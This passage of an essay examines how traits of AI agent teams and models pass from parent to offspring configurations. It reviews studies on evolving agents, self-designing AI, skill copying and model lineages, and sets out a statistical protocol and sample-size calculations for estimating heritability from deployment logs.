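For those traits, parentage accounted for 36 to 53 percent of the modelled variance. Saad Saoud stresses that this figure is not a heritability, because the four founders were deliberately distinct rather than sampled from a breeding population, and the two parents' effects were not simply additive.

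Saad Saoud predicted that inheritance would depend on the step-by-step process that builds the controller, but this prediction failed. When he replaced the process with a direct calculation, the offspring behaved much the same on average. Parentage also explained more of the variance in most traits, because the step-by-step process had been adding noise. Run-to-run noise hides inherited differences between teams in the same way.

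The crossed design would suit agent teams. An engineer could take four records, pair each one's planning instructions with the reviewing instructions from all four, and run the 16 combinations on the same jobs. Starting every combination with empty notes would be like measuring machines before they learn. The engineer would have to run each combination several times, because nobody can replay a run's random events exactly.

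### Groups that dissolve after every game

One experiment put agents into groups, but the groups had no offspring. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each deploy an assistant. Each user chooses one of three models and an attitude, Collective or Selfish. The assistant then plays one of the 512 strategies that the model had written, as short programs, for that attitude in that game.

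In every generation, the simulation drew random groups of 4 or 64 assistants until each had played four games. Each user then looked at one random other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. A user whose choice changed received a new strategy at random from the matching set. After 2,000 generations, the results depended strongly on group size:

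| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total reward on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation lasted better in small groups because some of them happened to contain only Collective agents and had very high welfare. Such groups form by chance far more often when groups are small. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely Collective, but a random group of 64 almost never will be.

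This is first-kind selection, because each group dissolves after one game and leaves no successor. Group traits such as welfare therefore have no calculable heritability. Group size changed how common each type of user became, which changed the average group.

The experiment also shows what is lost when users copy a label without its contents. A user who copies a successful neighbour gets the neighbour's model and attitude but not the strategy that earned the money. Willis and colleagues report how far apart a model's Collective and Selfish strategies are, in units of the typical spread within each set. If that distance is d and half the agents have each attitude, then attitude accounts for

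d² / (d² + 4)

of the variance in behaviour. The same figure is the slope to expect between the user who is copied and the user who copies, since the new strategy is a fresh draw from the same set. For Claude Haiku 4.5, d was 2.0 in the public-goods game, which gives 0.50. In the shared-resource game it was 0.7, which gives 0.11.

A new team would also inherit only part of its parent's design if it kept the parent's list of roles and model but someone wrote new prompts. How much of the parent's behaviour survives would depend on how much the roles constrain the prompts.

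### When an AI redesigns its successor on purpose

In most experiments so far, the rewriting model had no goal. Increasingly, AI systems study why an agent failed and design a better one, which allows improvements gained during an agent's life to pass to the next generation, as in Lamarckian inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this kind of inheritance with ordinary selection in a mathematical model.

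In Lo and Zhao's main example, a change in conditions moves the best behaviour from 0.40 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare type spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, the common lineage learns, closing 10 percent of its gap to the new optimum each generation. Under what they call agent-directed evolution, agents also create variants of themselves and keep the best one before they learn. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

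| Mechanism | Generations until 99% of the lost growth has returned | Slope of offspring on parents |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 1 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 0.90 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | about 0.68 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 | about 0.49 |

Lo and Zhao calculate how the lineages change over generations but not the parent-offspring slopes, which can be derived from their rules for a single generation. The two lineages start 0.20 apart and are 0.18 apart after one round of Lamarckian learning, so offspring keep 90 percent of the difference between their parents. With one variant per generation, the gap shrinks by a further quarter on average. The faster agents deliberately improve, the less of their parents' differences the offspring keep. Lo and Zhao observe that selection weakens as the lineages converge, and that learning and search then drive nearly all the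 change.

Redesign would have the same effect on teams. If one capable AI repairs every team's record according to the same idea of good practice, weak teams catch up with strong ones. The company's average rises quickly, mainly through transmission bias, while heritability falls. The company's choice of parent team may then matter little.

Some evidence from single agents suggests that a parent's rank can be a poor guide to its child's. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a method that examines the records of a whole population before rewriting one parent. In three runs on a set of coding tasks, the parents of the best agents had solved 42, 37 and 41 tasks, fewer than the median agent had at the time. The improvement came from what the rewriting system learned about the population.

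*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) found something similar when AI agents designed training algorithms. In 26 of 50 comparisons between two selected parents, the best descendant came from the lower-scoring parent, which is about what chance would produce. This doesn't show that scores aren't heritable, because the comparisons included only parents that had already passed selection and so may have had similar scores, and because a lineage that gets more attempts tends to have a better best descendant. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) uses a fairer design, in which each of 16 parent agents starts three separate branches with the same rewriting process and allowance.

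Acquired improvements can also spread without passing from parent to offspring. In *TerraLingua* (2026), simulated agents reproduce and die, but the texts they write stay in their world, where any later agent can read and extend them. An agent's behaviour may therefore depend partly on texts written by unrelated agents. The texts work much like a live store of notes that all teams share.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that allocation is the program's fitness. Because a program can change everything at once when it designs a successor, the model replaces small random mutations with a branching tree of designs that never returns to an earlier one.

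In this model, the success of a program's descendants matters more than its own. Suppose one program leaves three successors, and every later program in its line leaves one. Another program leaves two successors, as does each of its descendants. After five generations, the first line has 3 members and the second has 32. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line its lineage exponent, and proves that a descendant's exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher. He also shows that average fitness need not increase, because a program may design successors worse than itself.

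Average fitness is guaranteed to approach the highest level that any program in the tree can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. The locked copies preserve each success while other lines keep changing. An engineer can create the equivalent of a locked copy by restarting an unedited copy of each good team alongside its redesigned offspring.

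Harris counts a trait as heritable only if every possible successor of a program with the trait also has it, which is a stricter test than a parent-offspring slope. This definition is closer to copying fidelity, since it doesn't depend on whether programs differ. His model also assumes that programs do not learn from one another when they design successors. Real systems already break this assumption. In Evolving Agent Teams, for example, the supervisor rewrites roles and record-keeping after studying the reports of all earlier teams.

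Deliberate redesign can also carry a mistake into every lineage. Lo and Zhao consider agents that aim at the wrong target because a flawed test guides them. More search brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their test scores keep improving. Selection on real results can still correct the population, but only if some lineage has kept the right behaviour, and the correction is slow when the error is small. In their example, if the test led agents to 0.55 when 0.60 was best, selection would work about 16 times more slowly than against the original behaviour of 0.40. If a company's AI tuned all its teams to a faulty measure of review quality, no lineage would keep the right behaviour unless the company had left some teams' records alone.

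## How could heritability be measured across real deployments?

A company that keeps deployment logs could plot each offspring team's review rate against its parent's and fit a line. The slope would probably be positive, but that alone would not show inheritance, because the two teams often share much more than a record. They may serve the same customer, run on the same base model and answer to the same engineer.

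### Resemblance without inheritance

Geneticists split a trait into an inherited part, G, and a part due to surroundings, E. Walsh, Visscher and Lynch (2021), in *Resemblance Between Relatives*, show that the covariance between two relatives then has four terms. For a parent and its offspring, with G′ and E′ standing for the offspring, the formula is

Cov(parent, offspring) = Cov(G, G′) + Cov(G, E′) + Cov(G′, E) + Cov(E, E′)

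Only Cov(G, G′) is inheritance. Cov(E, E′) is positive when parent and offspring have similar surroundings, such as a department that demands review from every team it hosts. Cov(G, E′) is positive when the parent's records and the offspring's surroundings affect the trait in the same direction. For example, if managers give the riskiest jobs to teams whose parents had strict records, those jobs will raise the offspring's review rate further. Walsh and colleagues note that researchers can often design experiments that make all three terms involving E zero, but ordinary deployment logs don't come from such experiments.

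A base model shared by every team makes the teams more alike but does not raise the slope. But if teams run on different models and each offspring keeps its parent's model, the slope will include differences between the models. Those differences count as inherited because the configuration names the model, though they would disappear if the company moved all its teams to one model.

The engineer's influence is harder to separate from the record's. Suppose an engineer who likes thorough review discards the parent team's reviewing prompt and writes a new one from habit. The offspring will still resemble its parent, even though none of the parent's text survived, because the same person shaped both.

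### Prompts and skills from unrelated teams

Teams also take parts from teams they do not descend from, much as bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. Skills are the best documented case. They have no central registry, so developers reuse them by copying folders between repositories (shared project folders). *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 50.5 percent of them were exact copies of another file in the collection.

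*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dated change histories of skill files to work out which repositories had copied from which others, covering 2,193,119 cases in which a repository acquired a skill. Repositories copied whole catalogs of skills far more often than single skills, and a few sources supplied almost all the copies. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying.

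Borrowing can raise or lower the slope. If a parent and its offspring both install their department's favourite catalog, they will resemble each other for a reason other than descent, which can raise the slope. If new teams replace part of what they inherited with a popular skill, the slope falls. Suppose the skill sends half of all changes to the reviewer, and each new team uses it for half of its work and its parent's rules for the rest. If two parent teams send 20 and 80 percent of changes to the reviewer, their offspring will send 35 and 65 percent. The slope is then 0.5, whereas exact copying would give 1.

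A borrowed skill usually stays as it was when copied. Seddik found that only 20.9 percent of copies followed a later edit of their source. The copy then passes down like any other part of the record, so an engineer who logs the date and source of each borrowing has most of the data an analysis needs.

### Agents with pooled parents

Some systems mix lineages on purpose. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. In each round the system picks two parents from an archive, favouring agents that solve many tasks and that solve different tasks from their nearest rivals, and pools both parents' code changes, failed attempts and work logs. Each parent then reads the whole pool and produces a modified version of itself, so every child starts from one parent's code but draws on the experience of both.

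For comparison, Weng and colleagues ran a version in which each agent learned only from its own history. Both versions produced the same number of agents. The best agent in the pooled version drew on 17 ancestors and solved 71.0 percent of a set of software repairs. The best agent in the isolated version drew on 9 and solved 56.7 percent. The best pooled agent had also combined eight of nine useful tools that agents had invented, while the best isolated agent had five.

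An analyst estimating a parent-offspring slope from such a system would have to decide which agents count as parents. Counting only the code parent leaves out whatever the child learned from the other parent. Averaging the two parents gives both of their children the same parental value, so any difference between the children becomes noise. A regression with separate slopes for the code parent and the other parent is better. Most agents still share many ancestors after a few rounds, though, so the parent-offspring pairs are far from independent.

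Pooling also removes the differences between parents that are needed to measure heritability. Weng and colleagues inserted bugs into agents and counted the rounds until the system repaired them. An agent paired with a healthy one recovered in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for an isolated agent. The bug was a difference between parents, and pooling erased it within a generation or two, much as deliberate redesign would.

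A model upgrade can also inflate estimates of heritability from logs. Both versions of the experiment ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of the rounds and then on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Early agents and their parents would tend to score low, and late agents and their parents high, so a regression over the whole run would show a positive slope even if nothing had passed from parent to child in either period. A company that has upgraded its models should fit the regression separately before and after the upgrade.

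Weng and colleagues call the group their unit of evolution, but a group lasts for one round, its two children enter the archive separately, and any two agents can form the next pair. They also told the technology news site VentureBeat that a user would deploy a single evolved agent. The work therefore shows how pooling makes descent among agents harder to trace, but it does not settle what a whole team passes on.

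### A protocol in eight steps

No one appears to have run the following protocol on agent teams. It combines methods that breeders and field biologists use with controls from the experiments on single agents.

The company first records descent when a team starts. The log should hold codes for the new team and each parent, the exact text of the record, the engineer's edits, the source of any borrowed part, and the model version. This guards against mistaken parentage, which lowers the parent-offspring slope. If a quarter of the recorded parents are really unrelated teams, a true slope of 0.5 will look like 0.375. Reconstructing descent afterwards is risky. Seddik checked a reconstruction method against 1,534 folders in which an installer had noted where a skill came from. The method named the noted source in only 26.7 percent of them and usually credited a large catalog instead.

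Next, the company chooses its traits and writes down how it will measure and analyse them, so that it cannot select only the favourable results afterwards. If it tests 20 traits and none is heritable, on average one will still pass a 5 percent significance test. A small pilot helps to drop traits that the test cannot measure. When Saad Saoud crossed simulated machines, 26.9 percent of them had not recovered from a disturbance when the observation ended. All of these received the same maximum value, which hid any differences between them. A review rate has the same problem if many teams review everything.

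The third step is the common-environment test. The company restarts every parent team from its record and runs it alongside its offspring in random order, on the same jobs and with the same tools and model version. This removes differences caused by the customer, the jobs or a model update between generations. Earlier measurements of the parents cannot replace this test. Biologists do the same with common gardens. The cottonwoods that Shuster and colleagues studied had grown on one site for 14 years, with copies of each genotype scattered around it, so a better spot in the garden could not easily explain why one genotype attracted certain insects.

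The company then swaps configurations across base models. Suppose a team on model M reviews 80 percent of its work, a team on model N reviews 40 percent, and their offspring do the same on the same models, so the parent-offspring slope is 1. If the first team's configuration gives 42 percent on N and the second's gives 78 percent on M, the models account for nearly all of the difference and the prompts for almost none. Without the swap, the company might copy the first team's prompts into all its teams on N and raise their review rate by only two percentage points.

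Fifth, the study would run every team repeatedly over several days, so that chance effects of a single run or day are not mistaken for a property of the record.

The sixth step adds controls. An unselected line, like the neutral populations in the market experiment, shows any drift caused by rewriting. In a zero-change line, the company redeploys records unedited. These offspring should match their parents on average, and if they do not, something in the test changed between the two measurements. The zero-change line also shows how much editing reduces the resemblance between parents and offspring. If unedited records give a slope of 0.8 and edited ones give 0.5, editing has removed three-eighths of the resemblance. An easy extra control is to pair each parent with an unrelated new team that has the same department and engineer. A positive slope across these pairs can only come from what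 the paired teams share.

The seventh step is to fit variance components, which estimate how much of the variation in a trait comes from each source. Software does this by comparing teams that share one thing but not another, such as a record but not a department. *A guide to using a multiple-matrix animal model* explains how biologists include the year of measurement or the rearing environment as separate sources, and adds that this works particularly well when researchers also swap young animals between parents. The equivalent for teams is assigning engineers and departments to new teams at random. If every offspring team keeps its parent's engineer and department, no software can separate the effects of parent, engineer and department.

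Suppose the components of the review rate are 40 for records, 20 for engineers, 30 for departments and 10 for chance, a total of 100. The slope then depends on how the company compares parents and offspring:

| Comparison | Covariance | Variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, with the same engineer and department | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Identical jobs, same engineer | 60 | 70 | 0.86 |
| Identical jobs, engineers assigned at random | 40 | 70 | 0.57 |
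| Normal work, engineers and departments assigned at random | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |

Heritability estimated from the logs is more than double the true value. The clean test also gives too high a figure for forecasting, because identical jobs remove the variation between departments from the total. A company that selects teams by their results in normal work needs the 0.40, which is the variation caused by the records, as measured in the test, divided by the total variation in normal work.

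This kind of modelling is not always necessary. *Estimating Heritabilities and Genetic Correlations* compared it with simple parent-offspring regression in one population of wild animals and found no overall difference in the heritability estimates. The two methods' estimates will probably differ more in companies with strong departments and loyal engineers.

The last step is to test the heritability estimate by selection. Suppose the company measures 200 teams in normal work, where the standard deviation is 10 points. It starts one new team from each of the best 40 and one from each of the worst 40, with departments and engineers assigned at random. The chosen parents average about 14 points above and below the mean. A heritability of 0.40 predicts that the two groups of offspring will differ by about 11 points, while an estimate of 0.90, the figure from the logs, predicts 25. With 40 teams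 in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, small enough to distinguish the two predictions. Selecting in both directions, as Wade did with beetles, also cancels any drift shared by both groups. If the difference matches neither prediction, the company has missed a source of resemblance, or the relationship between parent and offspring scores is not linear.

### How many teams would it take?

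The standard error of a slope is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. When parents and offspring vary equally, it is approximately

standard error = √((1 − slope²) / (pairs − 2))

For a true slope of 0.5, this gives the following:

| Independent pairs | Standard error | Range that would contain 95 percent of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
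| 800 | 0.03 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

Fifty pairs are enough to show that a trait with a slope of 0.5 is heritable, but not to distinguish a slope of 0.3 from one of 0.7. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. A weakly inherited trait with a slope of 0.1 would need about 780 pairs for an 80 percent chance of reaching significance.

Klein, DeFries and Finkbeiner (1973), in *Heritability and genetic correlation*, calculated standard errors for several methods and advised against quantitative genetic studies, including those of correlations between traits, with fewer than 400 families of four. Agent teams have an advantage over such families when an engineer copies them whole, because estimating heritability then does not require doubling the slope on a single parent, which would also double its standard error.

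A company with a fixed budget also has to choose between running more teams and repeating each team more times. In the earlier case, records contribute a variance of 1 to each run and chance contributes 3. Suppose that edits reduce the true slope between records to 0.5, and that the budget covers 720 runs, half for parents and half for offspring.

| Runs per team | Pairs | Expected slope | Standard error | Slope divided by error |
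|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 0.125 | 0.052 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.089 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.375 | 0.150 | 2.5 |

Three runs per team give the clearest signal here. Dividing the expected slope of 0.25 by the repeatability of 0.5 gives the slope between records, 0.5. With less noise, running more teams once each would give a clearer signal.

Weng and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 software repairs costs about $120 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those prices, 720 runs would cost about $86,000 or $266,000, and a team of several agents would probably cost more than one. Their shorter programming exercises cost $20 per 60 tasks with Haiku, which would lower the total to about $14,000. Choosing parents that differ widely also saves money. Doubling the variance among 50 parents cuts the standard error from 0.12 to 0.09, if the relationship is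 linear and the scatter around the regression line stays the same.

All these figures assume independent pairs. Suppose the company has 200 offspring from only 40 parents, five from each. Each parent's measured review rate differs by chance from what its record usually produces, but its offspring reflect the record, so all five tend to miss the fitted line in the same direction. If copies are exact and half of the measured variance comes from records, the standard error is 0.09, compared with 0.06 for 200 independent pairs. The 200 offspring give about the same precision as 86 independent pairs. Even an unlimited number of offspring from the same 40 parents could not bring the error below about 0.08.

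Ignoring the correlation among sibling teams makes the reported error too small. *The effect of ignoring the correlation among siblings* derives this bias algebraically. Correlation among more distant relatives causes the same problem. If all 40 parents descend from two founding records, and one engineer has edited every team in one of the two lines, that engineer's habits affect a large part of the data. The remedy is to include the whole family tree in the statistical model, or to start from as many unrelated founding records as possible.

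### Family trees of models

Large public records of descent exist for AI models, though not for teams. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Many are fine-tunes, made by training an existing model further, and their pages name the parent. The study compared the short descriptions attached to each model, which list properties such as its licence, languages and task.

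Laufer and colleagues found that related models had more similar descriptions than random pairs, as inheritance would predict. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If changes were random, each child would resemble its parent more than its sibling, because it would be one step from the parent and two from the sibling. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes come fast and in a consistent direction. Children tended to support fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'. For teams, this kind of consistent difference between parent and child is called transmission bias.

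Copying fidelity is a poor guide to heritability for licences too. The licence changed in only 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, but many unrelated models also have matching licences, because permissive licences, mainly two of them, make up over 60 percent of all licences on the site. Shared tools may also explain some resemblance. About 30 percent of derived models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which software inserts regardless of the parent model.

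The number of pairs in such data can overstate how much independent information they contain. Laufer and colleagues point out that one model with 500 children yields 124,750 pairs of siblings. Because those children share one parent, they contribute only one parental value to a parent-offspring slope.

Developers can choose whether to report a model's parent on Hugging Face, and nobody checks what they report. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover parentage from the models themselves. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the examples it trained on, and its children keep much of that gain. A true parent should therefore differ from its child mainly on the examples used to fine-tune the child, and the child should do better on them. This asymmetry shows which model came first. The method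 scores every possible parent-child pair and finds the tree with the highest total score.

In 25 families built for testing, the method identified the right parent 74 percent of the time when the researchers used the original training examples. Guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time in a family of seven. The method assumes that the analyst knows the family's first model and has every member of the family and a list of all the training tasks, which is rarely true outside a test.

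### Descent inferred from behaviour

*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses only a model's answers, so it also works on models that companies offer only over the internet. The researchers put 600 questions to each model, convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compress the lists into one short vector. Models with similar vectors behave similarly. In a test on 83 documented pairs of related models and 83 random pairs, drawn from 305 models, the method scored related pairs higher than random pairs 99 percent of the time. It also helped where documentation was vague. The makers of the model Vicuna had said only that they fine-tuned a version of Llama, and its vector fell among the original Llama models, which suggests that they started from one of those.

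The test was easier than tracing teams would be, because two models picked at random from 305 usually have little in common, while a company needs to tell a parent from a sibling or a cousin. Similarity is also the same in both directions, so the vector cannot show which of two models came first.

A method that identifies parents by their resemblance to their offspring would bias a study of heritability. An offspring that lost its parent's behaviour would drop out of the data or be assigned a different parent, so the remaining pairs would show strong inheritance even if the trait were weakly inherited. An analyst must therefore establish descent from something other than the trait under study. For agent teams, the text and dates of the records are the obvious choice.

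### Registries of skills

The public records closest to team configurations are collections of skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) gathered files from GitHub and from a registry, a searchable list of skills, and ended up with 138,133 different skills from 20,556 repositories. *@skills* (2026) traced the entries in another registry, skills.sh, to 56,804 skill folders in 1,133 repositories. A marketplace called SkillsMP lists more than two million skills, according to *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026), but it records neither versions nor dependencies, so a modified copy appears as a separate entry with no link to its source.

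A list of who holds a skill today can be very misleading about who passed it on. When Seddik credited a repository with passing on a skill only if it had held that skill before the copier did, 13 of the 20 apparent top sources dropped out of the top 20, because they had adopted skills that had already spread.

These collections describe parts of agents. A skill file does not show which teams used it, what other roles those teams had or how much of their work they reviewed. Agents also decide whether a task calls for a skill, so a team may have one for months without loading it. The data could be used to study how skills spread and change, but studying team heritability also requires measuring the behaviour of parent and offspring teams.

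### What private deployments hide

Most of that behaviour stays inside companies. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) notes that many projects are not open source or do not publish their configurations. Destefanis and colleagues describe their 3.8 million files as a lower bound because they searched only public repositories. Even a company that published its configurations might withhold the jobs each team received, the changes its reviewer checked and the edits engineers made.

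The most damaging omission is probably the records of retired teams. Companies have little reason to publish them, so outsiders would see mainly successful parents, the same bias as with the blue tits that died before breeding. Outsiders also cannot see when a provider changes a model without renaming it.

A company could release enough data for others to calculate heritability without publishing any prompts. It would need to release a table with one row per deployment, including retired ones, that lists the measured traits and codes for the team, its parents, its engineer, its department and its model version. The table could identify borrowed parts by content hashes, which are short codes computed from a file so that identical files get the same code. Destefanis and colleagues used such hashes to find copies among their skills. With hashes, outsiders could see that two unrelated teams had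 installed the same skill, even if they could not read it.
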